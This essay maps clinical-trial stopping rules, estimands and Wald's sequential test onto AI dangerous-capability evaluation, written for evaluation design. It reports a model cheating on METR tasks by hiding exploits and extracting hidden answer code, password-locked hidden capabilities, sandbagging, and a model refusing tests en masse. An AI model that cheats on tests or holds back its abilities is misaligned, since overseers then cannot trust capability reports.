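# Futility stopping in clinical trials as a model for ending AI capability elicitation

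## Why trials stop early, and what it means to end elicitation

Futility stopping means ending a clinical trial early because the results so far make success unlikely. Medical statisticians have detailed rules for when to look at the data, how poor the results must be, who may see them and who decides. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities face a similar decision with much less guidance. They try to get a model to carry out a harmful task in a controlled setting. If it keeps failing as they try harder, at some point they stop and report that it lacks the capability. The developer may then release the model partly because of that report.

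Some trial rules carry over quite well to capability elicitation. The main problem is that trial investigators test a fixed treatment, whereas a capability that looks absent today may appear when someone invents a better way to elicit it.

### How a trial runs, and why it may end early

In the simplest trial, investigators randomly assign patients to two groups, called arms. One arm receives the treatment under study, and the other, the control arm, receives a placebo or the usual care. Random assignment makes the arms alike on average in everything else, so if their outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the treatment is the likely cause.

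To judge whether chance could explain their results, investigators start from a null hypothesis, usually that the treatment makes no difference, and work out how often data like theirs would turn up if it were true. If such data would be very rare, they reject the null hypothesis and claim an effect. They may claim an effect for a useless treatment (a type I error, or false positive) or miss an effect that exists (a type II error, or false negative). Designers usually hold the risk of a false positive to a fixed low level, often 5%, and then recruit enough patients to keep the risk of a false negative tolerable. A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a stated size if the treatment has one. A small trial has little power and will often miss the effect of even a good drug, so reporting that a trial found no effect is a much weaker claim than saying the treatment has none.

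Patients join a trial over months or years, so results accumulate long before the last patient finishes. An interim look is a planned analysis of these incomplete data. Each look adds another chance of a false positive, which statisticians have to correct for. But it may also allow investigators to stop early because the treatment clearly works, because it does harm, or because the trial is unlikely to show a benefit even if it continues.

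MADIT II, a trial of implanted defibrillators in people with coronary heart disease, was stopped early for benefit. It had enrolled 1,232 patients when an interim analysis showed 31% fewer deaths among those with the device. Continuing would have meant withholding the device from the control arm.

It is harder to set a rule for stopping a trial because of harm. *Pivmecillinam with Amoxicillin/Clavulanic acid as step down oral therapy* describes PACUTI, a trial of oral antibiotics for feverish urinary infections with resistant bacteria. The investigators expect very few serious events, so they cannot easily fix a criterion in advance. Their monitors have to weigh how frequent and severe the events are, and whether the drug probably caused them.

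The PACUTI investigators do give a number for futility. Once 165 patients, half the total, have joined, they simulate conditional power, which is the chance of eventual success given the data so far and an assumption about the patients still to come. Success means concluding that the new regimen is "non-inferior", or not worse than the comparison by more than an agreed amount. If the chance of success is below 5%, the trial counts as futile. THRIVE, a UK trial of drugs to prevent blood clots in people having treatment for superficial veins, also has a single check for futility at the halfway mark. Its protocol, *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, equates futility with having no prospect of a clinically meaningful effect. Stopping a futile trial saves money and frees patients to try something else.

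### Who looks, and who decides

The people running a trial should not see its interim results. An investigator who knows which arm is ahead may recruit or assess patients differently without meaning to, and a sponsor has a financial interest in the outcome. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring committee, typically three to seven people independent of the organisers, including at least one statistician and clinicians who know the disease. The protocol of MERINO-3, *Ceftolozane-tazobactam versus meropenem for definitive treatment of bloodstream infection*, is typical. The committee sees the accumulating data split by treatment group, and the investigators learn nothing of the interim results unless the committee recommends changing or stopping the trial.

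*FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024), by the law firm King & Spalding, describes these committees' main duty as recommending to the sponsor whether to continue, modify or stop a trial. The draft guidance, from the US Food and Drug Administration, is not yet in effect, and the FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) still stands. In THRIVE the recommendation goes to a separate steering committee, which may or may not endorse it. In PACUTI the investigators make the final decision but must explain in writing if they go against the advice. It matters most that investigators settle these arrangements beforehand. Under *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline on the contents of trial protocols, the protocol should state the interim analyses and stopping guidelines, who will have access to the results,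 and who makes the final decision to end the trial.

### What elicitation is, and what hangs on it

A trained language model may have abilities that a plain question doesn't reveal. Elicitation is the effort to get the model to show the most it can do on a task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, uses the word a little more broadly in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It includes any work after training that brings out a model's abilities to the level relevant to the evaluation. That level need not be the highest, but for dangerous capabilities it generally is, because a determined criminal will try more than the default settings.

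*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists the common techniques. Evaluators can write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts, and can give it tools such as a command line or internet access. They can have it produce several answers and pick the best, or have several copies of the model criticise one another. They can also place it inside an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop and feeds the result of each action back to it. METR (2024), a non-profit that evaluates models, adds fine-tuning, which is further training that can teach a model to follow instructions and use its tools properly. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

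*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure for using evaluations to decide whether a developer must act. Evaluators work out how a model could cause harm, design test tasks that stand in for parts of the dangerous activity (hazard tasks), and try to get the model to perform them. If it can, the developer acts, for instance by withholding the model from release. The level of performance that triggers such action is called a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's safety framework, which uses elicitation in the second stage of testing. If preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous capability, the developer tests in more depth, with fine-tuning and agentic tools, to see whether the model has reached the threshold.

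If the model fails the tests, the developer goes ahead with the release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this assumes a model probably lacks a capability when evaluators cannot get it to do well on the tasks. The evaluators may have done a poor job of eliciting the capability.

AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 cybersecurity tasks. In about 30% of its attempts, one model, labelled B4, did almost nothing but refuse. It typically submitted its apology through the answer tool hundreds of times in a row. Anyone reading only the final score would have counted these attempts as failures of hacking skill. AISI concluded that it could not comment on whether B4 could solve tasks it had never really attempted. Other models gave up partway or often wrote messages without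 calling any tool. The researchers thought that different prompts might help with the missing tool calls.

METR calls failures of this kind "spurious", such as a refusal, a bug in the agent software, or a prompt that accidentally cuts off the instructions. It contrasts them with "real" failures, which have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. The distinction is useful in practice but less clear than the names suggest, because METR lists insufficiently sophisticated scaffolding among the possible causes of a "real" failure. Even a "real" failure may therefore reflect the evaluators' tools more than the model.

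A score therefore primarily describes a configuration, which consists of a fixed model, elicitation method and token budget (the amount of text the model may read and produce before the evaluators cut it off). *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, similarly argues that a capability claim without an account of the elicitation behind it is "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

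### AISI's checklist

AISI describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and admits that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. In response, its Science of Evaluations team drew up a checklist over about two months to standardise practice across the institute. Much of it is standard experimental practice, such as establishing a baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot study and guarding against test material leaking into tuning data. Researchers also report results in a common format, including negative ones, so that colleagues do not repeat unsuccessful work.

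Leakage matters because elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. Evaluators who keep adjusting a prompt until it works on particular test items may get a score that holds only for those items. The Network recommends using two to five items for first experiments and most of the rest for tuning, while holding back a final 20–30% that nobody looks at until tuning is over. It refers readers to AISI's protocol for detail.

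Under the rest of the checklist, researchers should find and fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might improve its performance. AISI's published summary contains no test for when a team has exhausted these techniques, and nothing comparable to PACUTI's 5%. The institute treats the more creative side of the work as a set of evolving norms, overseen by a working group.

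### More attempts, or a better method

Suppose a developer is testing one model on one hazard task, breaking into a practice computer network. Its advisers have agreed that a success rate of 10% per attempt would be dangerous and that 1% would be negligible. The evaluators could conclude that the capability is present when it is absent (a false alarm), or that it is absent when it is present (a missed capability). These mistakes correspond roughly to the two kinds of error in a clinical trial.

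The evaluators begin with a simple method, a short prompt and a command line. They make ten attempts, the number AISI made per task, and all ten fail. This is weak evidence, because if attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time will still fail all ten about a third of the time. So they make ninety more, and the model succeeds once. At a true rate of 10%, they would expect about ten successes in the hundred attempts, and one or fewer would be extremely rare. They can safely rule out the dangerous rate of 10% for this configuration.

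Trial statistics suit this sort of work because each attempt resembles another patient on the same treatment, and each further attempt narrows the uncertainty about a single fixed quantity. An evaluator can calculate when to look at the results and when the remaining attempts have become pointless.

Now suppose a colleague spends two weeks building a scaffold that has the model keep notes and check its own work, and the success rate rises to 15%. The earlier estimate is still sound for the simple prompt, but the evaluators were wrong to conclude that the model was safe. A thousand more attempts with the simple prompt would only have made them more confident in that wrong conclusion. A new elicitation method is like a new treatment, and results from the old one don't guarantee how it will perform.

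Something similar happened in *The Elicitation Game*, which trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques succeeded, while activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it runs, failed. An evaluator who used only steering would have reported that the capability was missing. The paper also notes that people have elicited hidden capabilities from ordinary models, sometimes long after release.

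Drug regulators make a similar distinction. Petavy and Rantell (2025) present a draft international guideline on trials whose design may change along the way. Under its definition, the changes must be planned beforehand and based on interim data from the trial's own participants. Stopping for futility fits this definition. The guideline's scope excludes unplanned changes and those prompted entirely by information from outside the trial. In elicitation, a scaffold that someone else publishes next month would be outside information of this kind. Trialists can add a treatment to a trial already under way, but somebody has to have thought of it first. Nobody takes a drug's failure in a trial as proof that no drug could ever treat the disease, but reporting that a model lacks a dangerous capability is much closer to making that kind of claim.

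How much the claim must cover depends on the danger being assessed. Barnett and Thiergart think it may be justifiable to assume elicitation is adequate when the concern is misuse by people, since evaluators can have advantages that the public lacks, such as fine-tuning and a version of the model without safety training. When the concern is a model acting on its own, evaluators need to come close to the true limit of its abilities, and they may fail because they don't know about some elicitation methods or because the model deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumption in that case. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests are in general not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

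METR's guidelines include a stopping point for the search for better methods. Evaluators work on a set of development tasks, separate from the final test. They may stop once they have fixed every spurious failure and either dealt with all the major types of failure or, if new types keep emerging, dealt with the five biggest causes. This rule is based on the work already done, whereas PACUTI's is based on an estimate of what further work would achieve. METR's second option lets a team stop while it is still finding new, perhaps fixable, problems. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation using them. At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and METR suggests checking this afterwards by asking another team to try.

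## Defining what elicitation is meant to measure

METR's suggested check, asking another team to improve on a finished evaluation, works only if both teams measure the same thing. The second team might get a higher score because it allowed the model more tokens or excluded attempts in which the model refused. In that case it has measured something different, so its score doesn't show that the first team did a poor job. Medical statisticians had a similar problem with patients who stopped taking their drug or took something else as well. They now try to define the quantity they want to estimate, called the estimand, before designing the trial.

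### The estimand in a clinical trial

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, adopted its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* in November 2019. Statisticians usually call this guideline E9(R1), and the FDA published the American edition as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). The guideline defines an estimand as an exact description of the treatment effect that a trial is meant to find. It distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, which is the method of analysis, and from the estimate, which is the resulting number.

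An estimand has four attributes. Suppose investigators are comparing a new diabetes drug with a placebo. The treatment is the drug at a certain dose and schedule, along with any other medicines that patients may take. The population might be adults with type 2 diabetes. The variable is what investigators record for each patient, such as the change in blood sugar after a year. The summary measure turns these records into a single comparison, such as the difference in average change between the two arms.

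This still leaves a gap, because some patients will stop taking the drug when it makes them sick, and others will need extra medication because their blood sugar stays too high. E9(R1) calls these intercurrent events, which happen after treatment begins and affect what a measurement means or whether it can exist. The guideline doesn't treat them as flaws in the trial, since they also happen in ordinary care. They also differ from missing data. When a patient stops taking the drug but comes to her last appointment, the investigators have her measurement and must decide whether it answers their question. They lose a measurement they wanted if she misses the appointment.

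The guideline describes five strategies for intercurrent events, and investigators can use different ones for different events in the same trial:

- *Treatment policy.* Investigators use the result whether or not the event happened. A patient who took extra medication counts with whatever blood sugar he ended up with. This cannot work for death, after which there is nothing to measure.
- *Hypothetical.* Investigators ask what the result would have been without the event. They may have to offer extra medication for ethical reasons, for example, and still want to know how patients would have fared if it had not been available.
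- *Composite variable.* The event becomes part of the outcome. If a patient stops because the drug is toxic, the treatment has failed.
- *While on treatment.* Only results from before the event count. In a trial of a drug that relieves symptoms in terminal illness, investigators can measure the symptoms up to the patient's death.
- *Principal stratum.* Investigators restrict the population to patients who would have the event, or to those who would not. They may want to know how a vaccine affects the severity of infection among people who would catch the disease despite vaccination. They can't simply compare the infected people in each arm, because these may be different sorts of people.

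The best choice depends on who will use the answer. *Incorporating estimands into meta-analyses of clinical trials* (Remiro-Azócar, Polavieja and colleagues, 2025) discusses cancer trials in which patients in the control arm may switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse. In these trials, a treatment policy estimate compares the new drug with a course of care that includes the new drug. That comparison is of little use to a health system deciding whether to pay for the drug, because its patients currently can't switch to it. A hypothetical strategy fits the decision better, but investigators have to guess how the patients who switched would otherwise have done, and they can't check the guess against the trial data. The German assessment agency opposes strategies other than treatment policy, except for events such as death, while its counterpart for England and Wales accepts that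 other strategies might be useful.

Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, object that E9(R1) confuses questions with methods of analysis. They argue that the while-on-treatment strategy only specifies which data to use and leaves the estimand unstated. Nobody can identify the members of a principal stratum in practice, so doctors can't act on a result about them. Some hypothetical scenarios could never happen, such as patients continuing with a drug despite serious side effects. They prefer that investigators write out the protocol of the trial that would answer their question, including when a patient should stop treatment. If the protocol says to stop for serious side effects, a patient who does so has followed it, unlike one who stops because he doesn't like his doctor.

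Fang and Jin (2025), in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, find that E9(R1) lacks examples for trials that measure the time until something happens. They add a sixth strategy to handle competing events, such as a death from another cause in a study of deaths from lung cancer. Evaluators would also face competing events if they measured how many tokens a model needs before its first success, since a refusal can end the attempt before then.

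### An estimand for elicitation

Most capability evaluations have no control arm, so the estimand is a level of performance rather than a difference between treatments. E9(R1) also applies to single-arm trials, so this is not a major obstacle.

The treatment in a trial corresponds to the configuration in elicitation. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) also includes the agent's own rule for when to stop in that configuration. To support a claim about the model alone, researchers could test several scaffolds per model and several models per scaffold. They also need to specify the token budget as a number or a range, because success often depends on it.

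The population in a clinical trial corresponds to the tasks in elicitation. Suppose a model succeeds in 50% of attempts on easy tasks and 5% on hard ones. If 80% of the test tasks are easy, its average is 41%. If 80% of the tasks in the real activity are hard, the relevant average is 14%. Evaluators can calculate both averages from the same attempts if they know which mix of tasks they care about.

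The variable is whatever counts as success in one attempt, and evaluators also have to choose how to summarize it across methods and attempts. In the earlier example of the practice network, the simple prompt succeeded about 1% of the time and the scaffold 15%. An attacker would use the scaffold, whose rate is above the 10% that the advisers considered dangerous, even though the average of the two methods, 8%, is below it. If the attacker can make ten independent attempts with the scaffold and needs only one to work, the chance of success is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. The threshold has to change with the summary, since 10% per attempt is equivalent to about 65% over ten attempts. The chance of at least one success in ten is a suitable summary when an attacker can retry easily and unnoticed, but less so when every failure takes months of work or alerts the police.

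Evaluators must also decide whether they want an upper bound on what people could do with the model or on what the model itself might do in deployment. For the first, they can compare their own labour and skill with those of the people they are worried about. A team of a hundred full-time contractors is probably more capable than the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, but it is less capable than all machine-learning researchers combined. A large and skilled team isn't enough to establish the second bound, because the model may have held back during testing, and some input in deployment could bring out dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the tests.

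Both bounds are easier to define for a fixed deployment, in which neither the model nor its surroundings change. Real deployments change as people publish new scaffolds and fine-tuning methods. A developer can treat such a deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeat the evaluation in each. This works as long as the model stays on the developer's own servers, because the developer can still respond to a bad result. If someone has stolen the model or the developer has published it, a later evaluation may come too late to help. The estimand therefore also needs a date or a period.

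Researchers can also run a trial on people when the concern is what people can do with AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out 33 guidelines for studies that randomly assign participants to different levels of access to an AI system and measure how they perform. The participants are the population and access is the treatment, so the guidelines do not cover repeated attempts by a model working alone. Some of the advice still applies, such as pinning the model version so that an update doesn't change the treatment during the trial. The guidelines also warn about control participants who use a model without permission. This would be an intercurrent event under E9(R1) and could make the AI look less helpful than it is.

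Evaluators rarely specify all of this. According to *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025), they tend to treat scores as measurements of capability without defining "capability", and different definitions lead to systematically different readings of the same results. METR's 2024 guidelines come closer than most to stating an estimand: a score should represent what people could probably get out of the model with a plausible amount of further work on it after training. However, "plausible" is imprecise. A fuller estimand might be the success rate per attempt of one version of the model without its refusals, averaged over a listed set of network-intrusion tasks. The model would use the best method that five experienced engineers could find in a month, with ten million tokens per attempt. Even this definition would need a rule for attempts that go wrong.

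### When an attempt goes wrong

Refusals, tool crashes, exhausted budgets and deliberate underperformance all change what a failed attempt means, so evaluators can treat them as intercurrent events. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on healthcare workflows, already separates crashes outside the agent's control from timeouts, loops and refusals. If an attempt finishes but evaluators lose the record, the result is ordinary missing data rather than an intercurrent event.

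Suppose a hundred attempts produce 8 successes, 62 ordinary failures and 30 refusals. AISI's model B4 did almost nothing but refuse in roughly that share of attempts. Under a treatment policy strategy, the success rate is 8%. If the evaluators drop the refusals, it is 8 out of 70, or 11%. If they count every refusal as a success, it is 38%. With a threshold of 10%, they could report the capability as absent or present from the same attempts, depending on how they treat refusals.

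The 8% might be the right figure for a chatbot whose users cannot get around its refusals. But a thief who has stolen the model can probably remove the refusals by fine-tuning, so the evaluators would want to estimate how the model would have done if it had not refused, which is a hypothetical strategy. The 11% is a good estimate of this only if the refused attempts would have succeeded as often as the rest. They may not have, since a model could well refuse most often on the tasks closest to a real crime.

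METR's advice on "spurious" failures resembles the hypothetical strategy. Evaluators can fix the problem and rerun the task, work around it and continue from that point, or count the attempt as a success. Trial investigators can't observe the same patient over the same year without extra medication, but evaluators can remove the refusals and start the task again. Hernán's objection to impossible scenarios is also weaker here, because an attacker with access to the model could remove the refusals too. Counting the attempt as a success is cruder, but it gives an upper limit on performance when rerunning is expensive. It is like a composite strategy in reverse, since a composite strategy counts a patient who stops a toxic drug as a failure.

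Runs that exhaust their budget are harder to classify. METR treats a wrongly set token limit as a bug, which evaluators should fix. If an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step carefully, METR puts the failure under "tradeoffs", a category where a fix that helps on one task may do harm on others. Evaluators may fix these failures, or make a reasonable effort on the development tasks and accept the failures that remain. But if the estimand already specifies the budget, an agent that uses it up has failed, and its case resembles that of a patient who stops treatment under the protocol's own rules.

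Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, fits the framework worst. Unlike a refusal or a crash, it may leave no sign in the transcript. The obvious question, how well the model would do if it tried, is again hypothetical. Fine-tuning may help to answer it if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training penalises it for doing so. But training might not change a model that holds back on only a few important tasks. Evaluators could instead restrict the estimand to tasks on which the model would try its best, but these form a principal stratum, and evaluators have no reliable way to tell which tasks belong to it.

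### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which an intercurrent event dominated the result. METR was estimating the model's 50% time horizon from its success on software tasks and the time skilled people need for them. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

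GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate changed enormously with the treatment of these attempts:

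| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Nearest strategy in E9(R1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Composite variable |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Hypothetical or principal stratum, badly estimated |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none published | Treatment policy |

METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which makes cheating part of the outcome, as a composite strategy would. But a patient who gives up a toxic drug has plainly not been treated successfully, whereas a model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly. The 11.3-hour figure counts only honest successes by a model that often cheats, so it may understate what the model could do if it kept to the rules.

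Under a treatment policy strategy, evaluators would accept the score whether or not the model had cheated, which is how METR got its figure of over 270 hours. The comparison with clinical trials fails here because a blood sugar reading still measures blood sugar after a patient has taken extra medication, but a model's score no longer shows that it can do the software task if it extracted the answer from hidden code. A developer worried about hacking might still be interested in these attempts, since finding exploits is part of hacking.

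Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated may not show how it would do without cheating, because this keeps only the attempts that happened to be honest. Some trial analysts similarly keep only the patients who followed the protocol. Both the FDA's edition and Hernán and colleagues warn that this can bias the analysis, because patients who comply may differ from the rest. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

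METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust, and 270 hours is far beyond what its tasks can reliably measure. It instead used other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

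METR's three figures estimate different quantities, so they are not a sensitivity analysis under E9(R1), where a sensitivity analysis varies the assumptions behind an estimate but keeps the estimand the same. More attempts would narrow the intervals but would not necessarily bring the figures closer together.

### Fixing the estimand before the stopping rule

Suppose a developer had to strengthen its safeguards once a model's time horizon reached 50 hours, and its evaluators could stop once the whole 95% interval was above or below that threshold. Their decision about GPT-5.6 Sol would depend on how they scored the same set of attempts. If they counted cheating as failure, the interval would end at 40 hours, so they would stop and report that the capability was absent. If they discarded the cheating attempts, the interval would include 50 hours and they would continue. If they counted cheating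 as success, the estimate would be more than five times the threshold, and they would probably be preparing to report that the capability was present.

The investigators in PACUTI, the trial of oral antibiotics, could calculate a chance of success at their interim look because the protocol had already defined success. Evaluators who copied their 5% rule without an estimand would have nothing definite to calculate. They could also wait for the results and then treat refusals or cheating in whichever way gave the more convenient answer. The guideline warns that changing the estimand during a trial can reduce its credibility. Investigators should normally amend the protocol, and should report whether they planned each analysis in advance, added it while the trial was still blinded, or added it afterwards. METR's rule for capability testing is that researchers should not choose which attempts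 to exclude or rerun in order to lower the total score. Some amendments are probably unavoidable, because models will find ways to cheat that nobody anticipated.

The estimand also determines what evidence could justify stopping. If it is the performance of a single configuration, the results of repeated attempts are enough. If it is the performance of the best method that five engineers could find in a month, the evaluators also need evidence about how the search for methods is going.

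## Sequential tests and group-sequential boundaries

If trial investigators test for a difference at the 5% level at five evenly spaced looks and stop at the first significant result, a treatment with no effect will appear to work about 14% of the time (Proschan, Lan and Wittes, 2006, *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*). The figure is 19% with ten looks and 37% with a hundred, and it approaches 100% as the number of looks grows.

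Five separate experiments, each tested at the 5% level, would produce at least one false positive about 23% of the time. Five looks at one trial produce false positives less often because each look includes all the data from the earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. But if the first looks come very early and each later look has many times more data than the one before, the false positive rate can approach 23%.

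Evaluators have the same problem when they keep checking whether they can report that a capability is absent. In the practice network example, a success rate of 10% per attempt is dangerous and 1% is negligible. An evaluator calculates a 95% upper limit on the success rate after every attempt and stops once the limit falls below 10%. This happens after 29 straight failures, or at attempt 46 with one success, attempt 61 with two, or attempt 76 with three. If the true rate is exactly 10%, each of these checks on its own has at most a 5% chance of wrongly putting the limit below 10%, but the chance that she stops at one of the four is about 10%.

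Zhou and Ji (2021) point out in *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* that checking for futility reduces false positives, since some trials of ineffective drugs end before they can succeed by chance. Checking for futility also increases false negatives, which in capability elicitation are missed capabilities.

Some Bayesian statisticians deny that repeated looks need any correction. They start from a prior belief about the drug, update it with the data, and stop when the probability that the drug works is high enough. That probability depends only on the prior and the observed data, whereas a false positive rate is an average over hypothetical repetitions of the trial. Zhou and Ji give an example with up to 1,000 patients in which investigators stop once they are 95% sure of a benefit. With five looks, a drug with no effect meets that threshold 13% of the time. Regulators generally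 want evidence that a design controls the false positive rate. A regulator who relies on reports from many AI developers has a similar reason to care how often their procedures give wrong results, especially if each developer chooses its own prior.

### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, the US military wanted to test munitions with smaller samples. Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every observation, and published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

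The test compares two exact hypotheses about the model's success rate, which for the practice network could be 1% and 10% of attempts. After each attempt, the evaluator calculates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if the rate is 10%, divided by their probability if the rate is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. A success multiplies it by 0.10/0.01, or 10, and a failure multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91.

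Before starting, she chooses a lower boundary A and an upper boundary B. If the ratio falls to A or below, she stops and accepts the 1% hypothesis. If it rises to B or above, she stops and accepts the 10% hypothesis. Otherwise she makes another attempt. The number of attempts is random, but the test is certain to end.

Let α be the probability of a false alarm when the true rate is 1%, and β the probability of a missed capability when it is 10%. The *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* article *Sequential probability ratio test* derives two inequalities:

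- β ≤ A(1 − α)
- 1 − β ≥ Bα

The second inequality holds because every sequence of results that ends at the upper boundary is at least B times as probable under the 10% hypothesis as under the 1% hypothesis. The probabilities of these sequences sum to 1 − β under the 10% hypothesis and α under the 1% hypothesis, so 1 − β must be at least B times α. The same reasoning at the lower boundary gives the other inequality.

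To target error rates α and β, the evaluator sets A = β/(1 − α) and B = (1 − β)/α. The true error rates differ somewhat from these targets because the ratio usually jumps slightly past a boundary instead of landing exactly on it.

The upper boundary alone also limits the chance of wrongly rejecting the 1% hypothesis. *Wald’s Sequential Probability Ratio Test* explains that if this hypothesis is true, the probability that the ratio ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, however many attempts the evaluator makes. Anytime-valid tests build on this property.

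Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the sequential test in many cases needs at least 50% fewer observations on average than a test with a fixed sample size.

### The test on the practice network

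Logarithms simplify the calculation because the evaluator can add instead of multiplying. Suppose she wants both error rates to be 5%. The lower boundary is ln(0.05/0.95), or about −2.94, and the upper boundary is +2.94. Each failure adds ln(0.90/0.99), or about −0.095, so 31 straight failures take the total past the lower boundary and end the test.

One success adds ln(10), or about 2.30, which offsets about 24 failures. After one early success, a model therefore needs 56 failures rather than 31, rounding up to whole attempts, before an evaluator can report that the capability is absent. The table gives the stopping points for a test that has not already ended.

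| Successes so far | Report "absent" at attempt | Report "present" if reached by attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | not possible |
| 1 | 57 | not possible |
| 2 | 82 | 19 |
| 3 | 107 | 44 |

The evaluators who used the simple prompt saw one success in a hundred attempts. With Wald's test, they would have stopped after 57 attempts if that success came among the first 31, and after 31 attempts if it came later.

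The actual chance of missing a capability in this test is almost exactly 5%, but the chance of a false alarm is only about 2%, because a success is such a large step that it usually carries the total well past the upper boundary. A test with a fixed number of attempts would need 61 for the same error rates. Wald's test needs about 39 on average if the true rate is 1%, and about 24 if it is 10%. A model at the 1% rate fails its first 31 attempts nearly three-quarters of the time.

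The test works less well when the true rate lies between the two hypotheses. At 4% the total has almost no tendency to move either way, so the test takes about 50 attempts on average. It ends with a finding that the capability is present somewhat less than half the time. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that for some problems the average number of observations at such intermediate values can exceed the number required by the equivalent fixed-size test. Gary Lorden designed an alternative to reduce the largest average number of observations. It runs two one-sided tests at once, using a third value between the original two. The developer's advisers have to decide whether 4% is dangerous, because neither test can settle that question.

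The number of attempts needed also depends heavily on how far apart the two rates are. If the advisers lower the dangerous rate from 10% to 2% and keep 1% as negligible, each failure adds only about −0.010 to the log-likelihood ratio. The evaluator then needs about 290 straight failures to stop, and each success cancels 68 of them. A model with a true rate of 1% would succeed about three times in 290 attempts on average, so most tests would take much longer. The standard approximation gives an average of about 850 attempts at that rate. AISI's transcript study used ten attempts per task, far too few to distinguish rates this close.

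### Looking in groups

Peter Armitage's sequential methods for clinical trials, introduced in 1960, required investigators to monitor results patient by patient, which was often cumbersome. In 1977 Stuart Pocock proposed analyzing results after each group of patients instead, which suits monitoring committees that meet only a few times a year. AI evaluators may also prefer to analyze attempts in groups, because they can run the attempts in parallel and then check the transcripts for refusals or cheating before counting the results.

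At each look in a group-sequential trial, investigators calculate a z-score, which is the difference between the arms divided by its standard error. In a trial with a single analysis, a z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction is significant at the 5% level. With several looks they need higher boundaries to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%. Proschan and colleagues compare Pocock's boundary with one that Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed in 1979. For five evenly spaced looks, the critical values are:

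| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.413 | 4.562 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.413 | 3.226 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.413 | 2.634 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.413 | 2.281 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.413 | 2.040 |

Pocock's boundary makes it fairly easy to stop early but harder to succeed at the final analysis. With five analyses, a trial that finishes with a z-score of 2.2 fails, although it would have succeeded with a single analysis. To keep 90% power, the trial must plan for 21% more patients than one without interim analyses, compared with only 3% more under O'Brien and Fleming's boundary. Pocock later cautioned against using his own procedure.

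O'Brien and Fleming's values fall because their boundary is constant for a running total of the evidence, rather than for the z-score. This total is the z-score multiplied by the square root of the share of data collected. Its boundary is 2.040 at every look, so a trial needs a very large effect to reach it early. A trial at the boundary would still have an even chance of success if the treatment made no difference to the remaining patients.

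A constant running total also avoids an odd result that can occur with John Haybittle's older rule, which requires a z-score of 3 at interim looks and 1.96 at the end. Suppose the z-score is 2.8 at the fourth of five looks, so the trial continues, and the last fifth of the data then goes against the treatment with a z-score of −1. The final z-score is 2.06, so the investigators claim a benefit on weaker evidence than they judged insufficient at the fourth look. Anderson, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years*, describe a family of boundaries that includes Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's as special cases, so designers can also choose a boundary between the two.

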